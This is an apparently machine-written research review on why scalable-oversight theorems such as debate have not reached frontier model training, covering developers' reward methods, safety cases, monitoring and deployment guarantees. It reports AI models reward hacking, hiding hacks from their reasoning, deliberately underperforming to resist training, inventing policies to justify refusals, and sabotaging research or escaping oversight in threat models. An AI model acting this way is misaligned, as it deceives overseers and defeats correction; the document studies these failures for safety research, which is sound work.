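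The researchers tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. Training the model on its own good responses to generated situations similar to the test only lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the responses to include reasoning about values, the rate fell to 3%. They achieved the same improvement with about 1/28 as much data from a quite different setting, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This model also did better on a broader assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

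These remedies change the examples a model learns from, but they don't address the problem the theorems are about, which is a judge who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

Anthropic documents one method in which an AI judges responses. When it published its new constitution in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The AI judge in Constitutional AI did something similar. There is therefore a good case that Constitutional AI itself reaches the third grade of influence, but only a single citation documents its link to amplification.

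OpenAI tends to describe individual rewards instead of the full training process. For GPT-5, it created tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, for example by disabling a web browser or removing an image that the user asked about, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do them. On a test with missing images, the earlier model o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version. This reward avoids much of the usual problem with judges, because OpenAI created the obstacle and so knows what an honest answer would be, but it only works for failures that a developer can set up deliberately.

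OpenAI described "deliberative alignment", a method it used for its o-series reasoning models, in a 2024 paper. A judge model reads OpenAI's safety policy and scores the trained model's answers against it, so the method is a form of RLAIF. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI hid the trained model's private reasoning from the judge because it was concerned that scoring the reasoning would encourage the model to reason deceptively.

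Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions theorems only as training data, not as results about how the model was trained. Google used human preference data and "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that drew on theorem-proving data, but the card doesn't explain the techniques. Google's 2023 report on the first Gemini models was more open about the source of one method, a recipe for generating safety data that was "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI. The recipe used Google's content policies as the constitution, and a language model revised responses and chose between them.

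### What the open-weight reports add

DeepSeek's reports describe which rewards it used and which it avoided. For the reasoning stage of R1, in January 2025, it used rules that checked answers and formatting. It avoided neural reward models at that stage because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. For open-ended questions, its December 2024 report on V3 describes using the Constitutional AI approach, with V3's own votes as feedback. By V3.2, in December 2025, another model was grading general tasks against a separate rubric for each prompt.

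Alibaba's report on Qwen3 (2025) describes a similar mixture. For reasoning, Alibaba used only 3,995 problems, each paired with a verifier. Later training covered more than 20 kinds of task and drew rewards from three sources: fixed rules, a model that compared answers with a reference, and a reward model trained on human preferences. The preference model handled questions without a reference answer, which are the hardest to supervise.

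Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes a more unusual judge: Kimi K2 itself, which compared pairs of its own answers against written rubrics. To keep the model's judgement accurate as it improved, Moonshot continued to train it as a judge on tasks with verifiable answers. This assumes that better judgement on mathematics and code carries over to essays and advice. Moonshot presented the method as a design idea and offered no theorem to support it.

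To prevent reward hacking, two of Kimi K2's rubrics forbade answers that opened by praising the user or explained why they were good answers. Moonshot's concern was reasonable, since the solver in DeepMind's baseline runs also learned to add favourable reviews of its own work, but rules like these only cover tricks the developer has thought of.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a model had learned a more elaborate way to get high scores. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general requests, with a smaller model as the judge, and had a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, grade the results. When the judge scored without reasoning first, the larger model's grades fell as the judge's scores rose, as usual. When the judge reasoned first, both rose, which looked like success. But the Llama model had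 learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request violated, and then write that the refusal was appropriate.

The judge's instructions already included a rule against manipulative answers. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A second, stronger judge is therefore not always an independent check. Liu and colleagues note that RLHF and RLAIF are still the predominant methods where nobody can verify the output directly, so developers have a good reason to want a better method.

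### Plans, and requests to accept oversight

In "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" (April 2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a better way to judge model outputs, which they call "amplified oversight". The goal is for people, with help from AI, to judge an output as well as they could if they understood all the reasons why the model produced it. A developer could then train the model on those judgements. Debate is one of the main methods they discuss. Their coauthors include Jonah Brown-Cohen, who worked on the debate theorems, and Zachary Kenton, who later led DeepMind's debate training experiment.

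This is a clear path from the theory to a frontier developer's research agenda. But Shah and colleagues presented amplified oversight as a research direction and did not report using debate to train Gemini. Another of their coauthors, Anca Dragan, helped invent CIRL and was also an author of Google's post on the safety of Gemini 4. Her involvement makes it more plausible that CIRL influenced Google's training, but doesn't establish that it did.

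Anthropic and OpenAI have also published statements of what they want their models to do. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to generally put safety first when its aims conflict, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic gives the practical reason that training is imperfect, so a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, and people can't yet verify whether a model is trustworthy enough to go without correction.

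The robot in the off-switch game defers because it is uncertain what the person wants. Anthropic wants Claude to give priority to oversight however confident Claude is in its own judgement. That would cover the case where the game's guarantee fails, which is when the machine is confident and wrong. But in the game, deference follows from the robot's incentives, whereas Anthropic has to train deference into Claude and then test whether the training worked.

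The constitution also contains hard constraints, which Claude should follow even if it considers them unethical. In pre-release tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was the first of its models to criticise this rule. A model can criticise a rule and still follow it, but the criticism shows that training a model on a rule doesn't ensure that the model endorses it.

OpenAI's Model Spec comes closer to the idea behind assistance games. In the October 2026 version, OpenAI wants its models to serve what people value, within firm limits and subject to human oversight, and to treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. An assistance game also distinguishes what a person wants from what the person says or does. OpenAI's stated reason is again practical, that more capable models need judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. As with accepting correction,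 a developer can train for this directly, without an assistance game.

### Is there really "no documented case"?

The table lists the methods each developer has documented for its released models. The last column gives the highest grade of influence that any of the four proposals has reached at that developer, including in research.

| Developer | Supervision documented for released models | Formal oversight result given as the basis | Highest grade |
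|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Preference data, AI rankings based on the constitution, supervised examples, reinforcement learning environments | None | 2 (debate) |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for reasoning, AI judges with a safety policy, rewards for admitting failure | None | 2 (amplification, prover-verifier games) |
| Google DeepMind | Human preferences, supervised examples, reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data | None | 2 (debate) |
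| DeepSeek | Automatic checks, AI judges, the Constitutional AI approach | None | None |
| Moonshot AI | Automatic checks, a model that judges its own answers | None | None |
| Alibaba | Automatic checks, AI grading against references, a preference model | None | None |

This fits what Bodkin and colleagues wrote, that there is "no documented case" of scalable oversight protocols in production at frontier labs. They said this in passing, in a paper about whether researchers understand the work that AI does for them, and didn't describe a search of developers' documents. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a scalable oversight protocol.

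The 2016 definition of scalable oversight is using limited human oversight effectively in training. Constitutional AI fits this definition well because it used no human labels for harm. Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google have all documented using the method or something based on it, so there are several cases of scalable oversight in this sense.

The statement is more accurate under the 2022 definition, which concerns systems that may outperform their supervisors. People can usually recognise a harmful answer, so Constitutional AI mostly does work that they could have done. DeepSeekMath-V2 is a harder case, because its verifier judges long proofs that few people could check quickly. But the verifier learned from proofs graded by experts, so it too applied human judgement to more proofs, not to proofs that nobody could judge. OpenAI's remark that other models helped supervise Astra's training,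 and the press reports of its universal verifier, are too vague to count as documentation. Bodkin and colleagues appear to be right about the four proposals backed by theorems or formal arguments.

### An accidental penalty at Google

Developers change their training when they measure a problem. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally based partly on the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking shortcuts, or by taking them without mentioning them in its reasoning.

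Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's longer safety report. Over the course of training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Features of its solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. At the start, the model's reasoning didn't mention the hack in 11.2% of cases, and by the end this had risen to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled, since

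1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1.

Google looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The comparison doesn't establish that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, which could have happened anyway as the model learned. The run was also small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply to Gemini 4 Argon.

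The result still supports a rule that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all try to follow, which is not to reward or punish what a model writes in its private reasoning. OpenAI researchers had published similar evidence in 2025 that penalising a model for planning to cheat could teach it to cheat without revealing the plan. The rule matters for oversight because developers read this reasoning, usually with the help of other models, to check whether a model is cheating. The evidence for the rule comes from training runs, and no theorem establishes how much reward pressure can be applied to a model's reasoning before it becomes misleading.

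Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that some of the company's training runs also broke the rule by accident, because several configuration errors caused them to reward private reasoning. Anthropic found this while it was producing new reinforcement learning environments (tasks and the code that scores them) faster than it could check them.

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because of reward hacking. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the training environments.

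In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the system, introduced a common specification for rewards and required a new review of every environment it had fixed. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, including rewards that a model could hack and tasks that didn't work. During the review, people sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

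To find out what these flaws could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had hacked or could hack. In simulations, the resulting model attacked computers outside its test environment, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models misbehaved to the same degree. The contrast is good evidence that flawed rewards can cause serious misbehaviour. It doesn't show what share of the problems in released models comes from flawed rewards, which Anthropic says are not the only cause.

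Researchers are also starting to describe these effects mathematically. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the original amplification proposal, is a co-author. Unlike an oversight guarantee, the framework is meant to explain why a model's behaviour changed, using measurements from its training run.

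## Why do the theorems not carry over to training?

A theorem about debate is one step in the argument that a trained model is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the other steps. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. All four researchers were at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, co-invented debate.

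Their setting is an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model to do AI research. The model works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The main worry is that the model might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The company has trained it through debate, and its case for safety rests on four claims:

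1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with any other strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the model is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment, because training continues.
4. A model with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The debate theorems apply to the second claim and support it only if human judgement is good enough. The first claim needs evidence that training converged and that the model explored its options properly. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

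### Good strategies that training doesn't find

A theorem can show that a winning strategy exists, but training has to find it through many small changes to a model's weights. Training may stop at a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either player even though a very different strategy would.

Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence that training can do better. Algorithms can efficiently solve games of the right type if a computer can list every strategy. Debate has far too many strategies to list. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word critiques. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, mentions other proofs, which cover convex losses. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so every downhill path leads to the bottom, but the losses of today's models usually aren't convex.

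*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) studies a family of games in which models learn by playing against themselves. It proves that if gradient training converges, it converges to an equilibrium. But there is no general proof that self-play reaches an equilibrium when the game has many players.

Details of the training algorithm can also matter. Many developers use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each output relative to others in a group. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) considers a simple version of self-play in which one output contains both players' strategies. If the output earns r in the first role and −r in the second, and both scores go into the same group, they cancel and the model learns nothing about the game. Using separate groups or separate models avoids this. No one could have predicted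 the problem from the theorems, though DeepMind's debate runs didn't have it because they compared different versions of the same turn.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies the learning problem directly. Its debaters don't know at first which arguments the judge will accept, so they learn from the verdicts. In one example, Alice can support her answer to a single yes-or-no question with a good argument or a bad one. If she uses the good one, the judge finds the true answer whatever Bob says, but if she uses the bad one, the judge adopts Bob's answer.

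Suppose Alice starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument. If Bob contradicts her, she loses and tries something else, and she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. If Bob agrees with her, she wins, so she has no reason to change and stays wrong forever. Bob would agree only if his objective gave him no reason to win. Lechner and colleagues show that one standard objective, minimising his worst-case losses, gives him no reason to win, because in the worst case he loses every debate whatever he does. They propose counting only the losses he could have avoided.

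Even that doesn't always work. In another example, Alice knows the answers to nearly all the questions, but to defend each one she has to guess which of two arguments the judge will accept. The right choice on one question doesn't help her with the next, so she can expect to lose half of these debates however well she plays. She doesn't know the answer to one other question, but she could learn it from a single verdict. If she instead guesses at random every time it comes up, she again loses half the time, so her worst-case record is no worse than before. She can therefore meet her objective and still be wrong half the time if that question keeps coming up, whereas debaters who cooperated to avoid mistakes would get it wrong at most once.

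Lechner and colleagues suggest exploring cooperation as an alternative to competition. But a developer can't simply reward debaters for making fewer mistakes, because nobody sees the true answers. The examples show that a solution can exist without training finding it, but they are deliberately difficult, so they can't show how often real training will fail. A pretrained language model already knows a lot about which arguments people accept, and DeepMind's debate training did improve accuracy.

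For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether training has worked. If Alice can't build stable arguments from subclaims she can answer, her average payoff should fall below a known threshold, so a developer could monitor the payoff without knowing the right answers. But the check works only if Bob has learned to respond well, which is part of what it is supposed to establish. A dishonest Alice could stay above the threshold against a weak Bob.

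### Strategies that a model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model does. Suppose Bob has a critique that would expose a false argument, but he writes it once in 10,000 attempts. If training samples eight critiques in each of 1,000 debates, the critique has a 55% chance of appearing at least once. If he writes it once in a million attempts, the chance is 0.8%, and training will probably never reinforce it.

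A model could also avoid a strategy deliberately, to prevent training from reinforcing it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. For example, Bob might never use a counterargument he wants to keep hidden. The reward curve would level off as if training had converged, and a developer might conclude that Alice's argument had no flaw.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can resist training in this way. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model to write faulty code when there was a sign of a safety evaluation. It passed about 65% of the tests without the sign and about 20% with it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for passing. A weakly trained version recovered much of its ability, but a strongly trained one kept failing when the sign was present.

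These models had been taught to resist, and they were fairly easy to catch. Another language model could distinguish them from merely less capable models, even without reading their private reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on good solutions restored the missing ability within about 100 steps. For debate on very hard questions, though, a developer may have no good arguments for the model to imitate.

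Jang and colleagues also tested frontier models that hadn't been taught to resist. Some reasoned about holding back when they had enough information about their training, but rarely did so when told only that they were in training. Deliberate exploration hacking is therefore possible, but these tests provide no evidence that it has affected the training of a released model.

Buhl and colleagues call the lack of exploration guarantees a "major gap" in their safety case. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't relying on weaknesses that Bob had failed to exploit. This would be a stronger test than playing her against slightly later versions of Bob, as DeepMind did. But it wouldn't help if Bob were also avoiding the winning critique.

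### Judges who make the same mistakes

The theorems show that, if their assumptions hold, debate gives nearly the same answers as having people judge every branch of every argument. Whether those answers are true depends on the people and on how the process combines their judgements.

Suppose Alice argues that a drug is safe. In one branch of the debate, "safe" means that nobody died in the trials, and in another it means that doctors may give the drug to children. A person who sees only one branch could judge it correctly without noticing that the word had changed meaning. Buhl and colleagues point out that cross-examination can prevent this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

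They expect random errors by judges to average out during training, so they worry mainly about systematic ones. Lechner and colleagues' results suggest more caution. Suppose a learner would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but the actual judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the true answers except when the feedback is wrong, and it can limit its mistakes to about k, plus a smaller term. In debate, some problems force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. If the constant were 1 and d were 20, a judge who was wrong 1% of the time could cause the learner to be wrong 20% of the time. This is again a worst case, but it means a low error rate for the judge doesn't ensure one for the model.

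There is good evidence that people make systematic errors. In the debates about scientific developments that Carro and colleagues ran, for example, many of the human judges began with the same false belief. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to make debate more robust to such errors. Suppose people are wrong on at most 1% of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may then replace the human answer with any other on up to 1% of questions. If both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that would survive errors in any 1% of the answers.

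The 1% has to refer to a particular set of questions. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet but on most of those that trained debaters would ask, because the debaters could learn to choose questions that people get wrong. The limit may also let Bob overrule too many answers. If there are 10,000 questions in total, he can overrule 100 answers, which may include every answer that matters to one debate. Wei Dai raised a version of this objection in a comment, and also asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions without known answers. Irving replied that more time and expertise would sometimes provide better answers to compare against.

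Developers want models to do many things for which nobody can state exactly what a right answer is. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research involves many "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example might be deciding whether a set of experiments is enough to show that a model is safe. A theorem can represent this task by treating human judgement as a black box, but it then contains no independent standard for judging whether the human is wrong.

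Training makes this worse because it removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Combining evidence from several reviewers may not help much, because reviewers who share a blind spot will all miss the same flaw. This might happen with copies of one model in amplification. Bowkis and colleagues think existing versions of debate and recursive reward modelling may fail on fuzzy tasks because these methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

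### A growing gap between judge and model

A judge who is good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about 10 games in 11. They took each language model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and estimated how well the model played as the overseer and as the opponent in four games.

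They used these estimates to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. These are their estimates for a total gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after reading both | 51.7% |
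| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate's lead is misleading, because a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time. More encouragingly, on one set of questions, more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters. If that continued, judges could keep up with debaters as models improve. But these debaters were following prompts and had not been trained to win, and DeepMind found that training taught debaters to exploit the judge. The percentages are also extrapolated from simple games, so they are better evidence that success falls as the gap grows than of how fast it would fall in real training.

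In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed work that seemed to show that simple oversight methods help people evaluate models. They found that the people probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

### After the model is deployed

A model can behave well in training and badly elsewhere. UK AISI's research agenda, *Learning Theory*, lists several possible causes, including unfamiliar inputs and prompts designed to cause failure. The change can be sharp. A single sign in the prompt was enough to lower the performance of Jang and colleagues' models. The debate theorems cover only the questions and strategies in the training game, so they don't rule out bad behavior elsewhere.

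Buhl and colleagues' answer is to keep training. Debate would evaluate the model's actions throughout its deployment, and the company would regularly update the model on the results. Suppose one decision can do at most ρ harm, and the model makes k decisions between updates. If debate still rewards the wrong answer in a fraction ε of cases, the total harm over T decisions is at most proportional to

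ρk√T + ρεT.

The first term becomes small relative to T as training continues, but the second doesn't, because more training can't correct errors in the reward. The bound is therefore useful only if ρ is small, meaning no single decision can do much damage.

The safety case assumes that sabotage requires many bad actions. Suppose the model takes 200 actions in a run and spoiling the research takes ten bad ones. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of ten or more in one run is about 1 in 25,000. But an average of 1% over 100 runs is also consistent with 99 perfect runs and one in which every action is bad. Buhl and colleagues would reset the datacentre between runs to make it harder for the model to coordinate its bad actions across runs, but they acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

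This part of the case fails when one mistake could be catastrophic. It also differs greatly from the plan of DeepMind's researchers, who would use the critic only in training.

### Cost and competition

Developers might not train with debate even if they trusted the theorems. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes debate training as compute-intensive because each prompt leads to several turns between models. According to the survey, developers mainly use self-play to generate data for training weaker models. Debate slowed training in DeepMind's experiments, which supports the survey's point about compute.

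For mathematics and code, developers can also train with the true answers instead of debate. In DeepMind's runs, this produced a better model, so a developer who has the answers has little reason to add a critic. Debate would be more useful on tasks without known answers, but developers can't easily measure whether it helps on those tasks. Pfau describes the default approach as training where reliable checks exist and hoping that the results carry over to other tasks. This takes little extra effort, and it may work well enough that developers don't look for a replacement.

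The evidence about release pressure is weaker. Anthropic has reported producing new training environments faster than it could check them, which shows that speed can reduce the quality of supervision, but not that a deadline led anyone to reject debate. Competition could weaken a guarantee that a developer did adopt. Irving expected developers to choose the allowance for systematic error "not based on what's safe, but based on what is competitive". He expected them to raise it until the model stopped making progress, then lower it slightly.

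That is a researcher's prediction about a method nobody has deployed. Developers don't explain in their system cards and technical reports why they left debate out. Debate's costs and the success of automatic rewards are documented, but it is conjecture that either of these, or release pressure, was the reason.

### A theorem that reached a released model

Google has trained and released a language model with a mathematical guarantee, although the guarantee is about privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained from the start with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives the guarantee for sequences of 1,024 tokens. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one sequence. For any set S of possible trained models, the training algorithm A satisfies

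P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ,

with ε at most 2 and δ about 1 in 10 billion. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a certain sequence was in the training data. Ignoring δ, studying the model can't justify raising that estimate above about 0.7%. An attacker who starts at 50% could reach 88%, so the guarantee limits what the model reveals without reducing it to nothing.

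The guarantee comes from two changes to training. For each sequence, the algorithm calculates how the weights should change and scales the change down if it exceeds a fixed size. It then adds random noise to the combined update. Each sequence can therefore have only a limited effect, and the noise helps hide that effect. The proof also assumes a particular method of randomly choosing sequences, so Google's engineers built that method into the system that loads the data.

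These assumptions concern what the training program does, and engineers can check them by inspecting the code. The proof doesn't require the model to reach an equilibrium, try every useful strategy or satisfy a wise judge. It holds even if the model learns nothing. The main difference from debate is that debate's theorems guarantee something about the behaviour that training produces.

The privacy guarantee is correspondingly narrow. It treats repeated sequences separately, and some documents could appear in the data up to seven times. For seven copies of a sequence, the standard calculation raises the bound from e² to e¹⁴, which is more than a million and gives almost no protection. The guarantee also doesn't make the model truthful or helpful. In a separate test, Google gave the model the beginnings of about a million training samples and it never reproduced the rest, whereas all the earlier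 Gemma models had memorised some text.

Private training also made the model much less capable. It scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 40% for the similarly sized Gemma 3. Google says it is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. VaultGemma shows that a theorem's guarantee can still hold when a released language model is trained, but it doesn't show that a developer would accept such a loss of capability in a frontier model.

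### Guarantees added at deployment

Another approach is to leave training alone and control what the finished model may do. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use conformal methods, which adjust a system's caution according to the errors it has made so far. An agent proposes several actions, including a safe default such as doing nothing. Weaker models score each one, and the system calculates a penalty Δ from how much their scores differ from those for the default. It then picks the action with the highest value of

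U − λΔ,

where U is the agent's own score and λ is the level of caution. After each action, the system observes the loss ℓ, which is 1 if something went wrong and 0 otherwise, and updates λ to

λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the target failure rate and η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. If α is 5%, one failure raises λ by 0.95η and each success lowers it by 0.05η, so 19 successes cancel one failure. If failures came more often than that, λ would keep rising until the system always chose the safe default, and then the failures would stop. The long-run failure rate therefore can't exceed 5%, even if an adversary chooses the tasks.

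Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and in about half the cases the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each solution in ten calls. With a 5% target, the system accepted a flawed solution 5.0% of the time, compared with 55% when it always took the most thorough one. But it solved only 14.3% of the problems instead of 29.0%. Always taking the safest solution would have solved 12.0%, so the system lost most of the benefit of the stronger solutions.

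This proof also needs no assumption about what the model learned in training. It does require an always-safe default action and reliable information about whether each action caused harm. The researchers knew which solutions contained flaws because they had arranged for them. A company might take months to discover a well-hidden flaw, or never discover it, and the system would meanwhile count the failure as a success and become less cautious. The guarantee also allows failures as long as they are rare on average, so Overman and Bayati don't recommend relying on it to prevent very rare catastrophes.

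## What do theorists and practitioners say about the gap?

Researchers don't always mean the same thing by the gap between theory and practice. In *The theory-practice gap* (2021), Buck Shlegeris distinguishes two gaps. He defines the "unaligned benchmark" as the most capable system a developer could train without knowing how it thinks or being able to point it at any goal they liked. The first gap is between this benchmark and the best system a safety proposal could produce if everything in the proposal worked. The second is between that ideal system and what developers can build in practice.

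Shlegeris thought the proposals fell short of the benchmark even in theory. Amplification, for example, builds its answers from steps that people can follow, while a model trained only for results might use concepts that people can't understand quickly, or at all. Such a model might accurately predict which molecules bind to a protein without having any reason a chemist could check, and an amplified system couldn't make that prediction.

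The gap between the ideal and what developers can build has more mundane causes. Human feedback needs constant quality control, and the best way to train powerful models may not suit a recursive method. The answers to some questions may also be too hard to compute. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. An overseer could confirm the flaw at once if given the factors, but could not realistically find it without them.

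That problem arguably belongs with the theoretical limits, and the line between the theoretical and practical gaps is blurry. The distinction still helps classify the failures of debate. Obfuscated arguments are a theoretical failure because they defeat the protocol even when both players do as well as they can. A critic that learns to attack every solution in capital letters is a practical failure.

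People's priorities depend on which gap they think is larger. Some expect good behaviour to carry over from tasks that people can judge to tasks they can't, which Shlegeris calls empirical generalisation. They see little wrong with the theory and want to improve the implementation. Others don't expect this, and think that even a perfect implementation would produce a system that was neither very capable nor very safe. Shlegeris gave about a 30% chance that researchers would find a scheme that clearly solved most of the known problems before anyone built general human-level AI.

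### Evidence from below human level

Irving, who co-invented the debate method and was chief scientist of UK AISI until 2026, doesn't trust empirical generalisation. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that developers' encouraging results all come from models that are still below human level in many ways, and that people can recognise most of these models' mistakes. He thinks behaviour could change suddenly once people can no longer do this, and that nobody has data on which way it would change.

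Irving's analogy is a Go program that trains against an opponent of fixed strength. It soon learns moves that work only against that opponent, then loses badly to a stronger one. Irving, a decent amateur player, noticed the same thing in himself when he played too many weak opponents. Training against a judge whose ability doesn't improve can cause a similar problem. In DeepMind's baseline runs, for example, reward kept rising as accuracy fell.

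Irving also said that "none of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale", not even in a simplified mathematical model of a superhuman AI. He has coauthored several debate theorems, but they hold only under conditions such as stable arguments, and he regards the general problem of obfuscated arguments as unsolved.

Geoffrey Irving doesn't think current experiments settle the matter, because today's debaters are too weak. In early 2026, on the Cognitive Revolution episode *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, he discussed the 2024 debates run by Akbir Khan and others. The judge in those debates couldn't read the story being debated, so an automatic check marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Honest debaters still tended to win when the researchers turned the check off. If the debaters had been playing well, this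 shouldn't have happened, because a dishonest debater could have invented any quotation it needed. The models were either bad at lying or disinclined to lie, and in both cases the experiment provides little evidence about debaters whose training has made them good at lying.

Irving sees three ways to study such debaters before they exist. The first is theory, where a researcher assumes a very capable model and works out which protocols would fail. The second is to design a small experiment around a problem expected to appear later. The third, which he says developers mostly rely on, is to train models as close to the future ones as possible.

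Obfuscated arguments are his main example of an obstacle that theory can describe, but they first appeared in Beth Barnes's debates between people, and the theory came afterwards. The episode therefore supports cleverly designed experiments at least as much as theory. It is also evidence against the idea that only companies with frontier models can discover what will go wrong, since the experiments involved no AI.

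Irving thinks developers do little theory because decades of machine learning have taught them that experiments work, and he allows that they "might be right". He added that they had gone from being a bit dismissive of theory to saying they wanted to do it, without doing much. He has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, though not recently, and now runs an organisation whose purpose is to supply the theory he says they lack. His claim that developers do little theory needs qualifying, because DeepMind's debate training team includes Brown-Cohen, one of the debate theorists.

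### Amodei's bet on generalisation

Irving traces the disagreement to OpenAI. He recalls sketching it on blackboards with Dario Amodei in 2018 or 2019. As Irving remembers it, Amodei expected good behaviour to generalise if developers trained a model on plenty of it and then scaled the model up.

Amodei's own statements support a similar view, but more cautiously. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) summarises his position that safety research should be worth doing as ordinary machine learning research, even for someone who didn't care about long-term risks. Researchers would then find out from experiments whether their ideas worked.

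On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Amodei, by then running Anthropic, discussed the proposals he had co-written. He said that in 2018 he and his colleagues believed human feedback wouldn't be enough and that debate and amplification would go further. But attempts at debate, he said, were "really limited by the quality of the model", because two models had to argue coherently enough for a person to judge them. He said such methods were very easy to come up with and that most of the work was in trying them and seeing what went wrong.

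This is the closest thing to a first-hand explanation of the gap from someone who co-wrote the proposals and leads a frontier developer. The history of RLHF gives it some support. Irving recalls that Christiano and Alec Radford tried RLHF on language in 2017 and that it didn't work. RLHF became standard after models improved, so debate's slow start doesn't show that debate will never be practical.

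Amodei and Irving both think that models have been too weak to debate properly. Amodei concludes that safety researchers need better models to experiment on, while Irving concludes that experiments on existing models can't reveal how debate will behave later, and that someone should work it out theoretically.

The podcast's host also asked Amodei whether people would need a mathematical proof that a model was aligned. He didn't take up the idea of a proof, and had said a few minutes earlier, "I think we're never going to have a guarantee". He hoped for a combination of training methods and an independent test based on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Developers would avoid training against the test so that the model couldn't learn to pass it. He expected alignment to be closer to learning to juggle more balls than to solving one famous problem.

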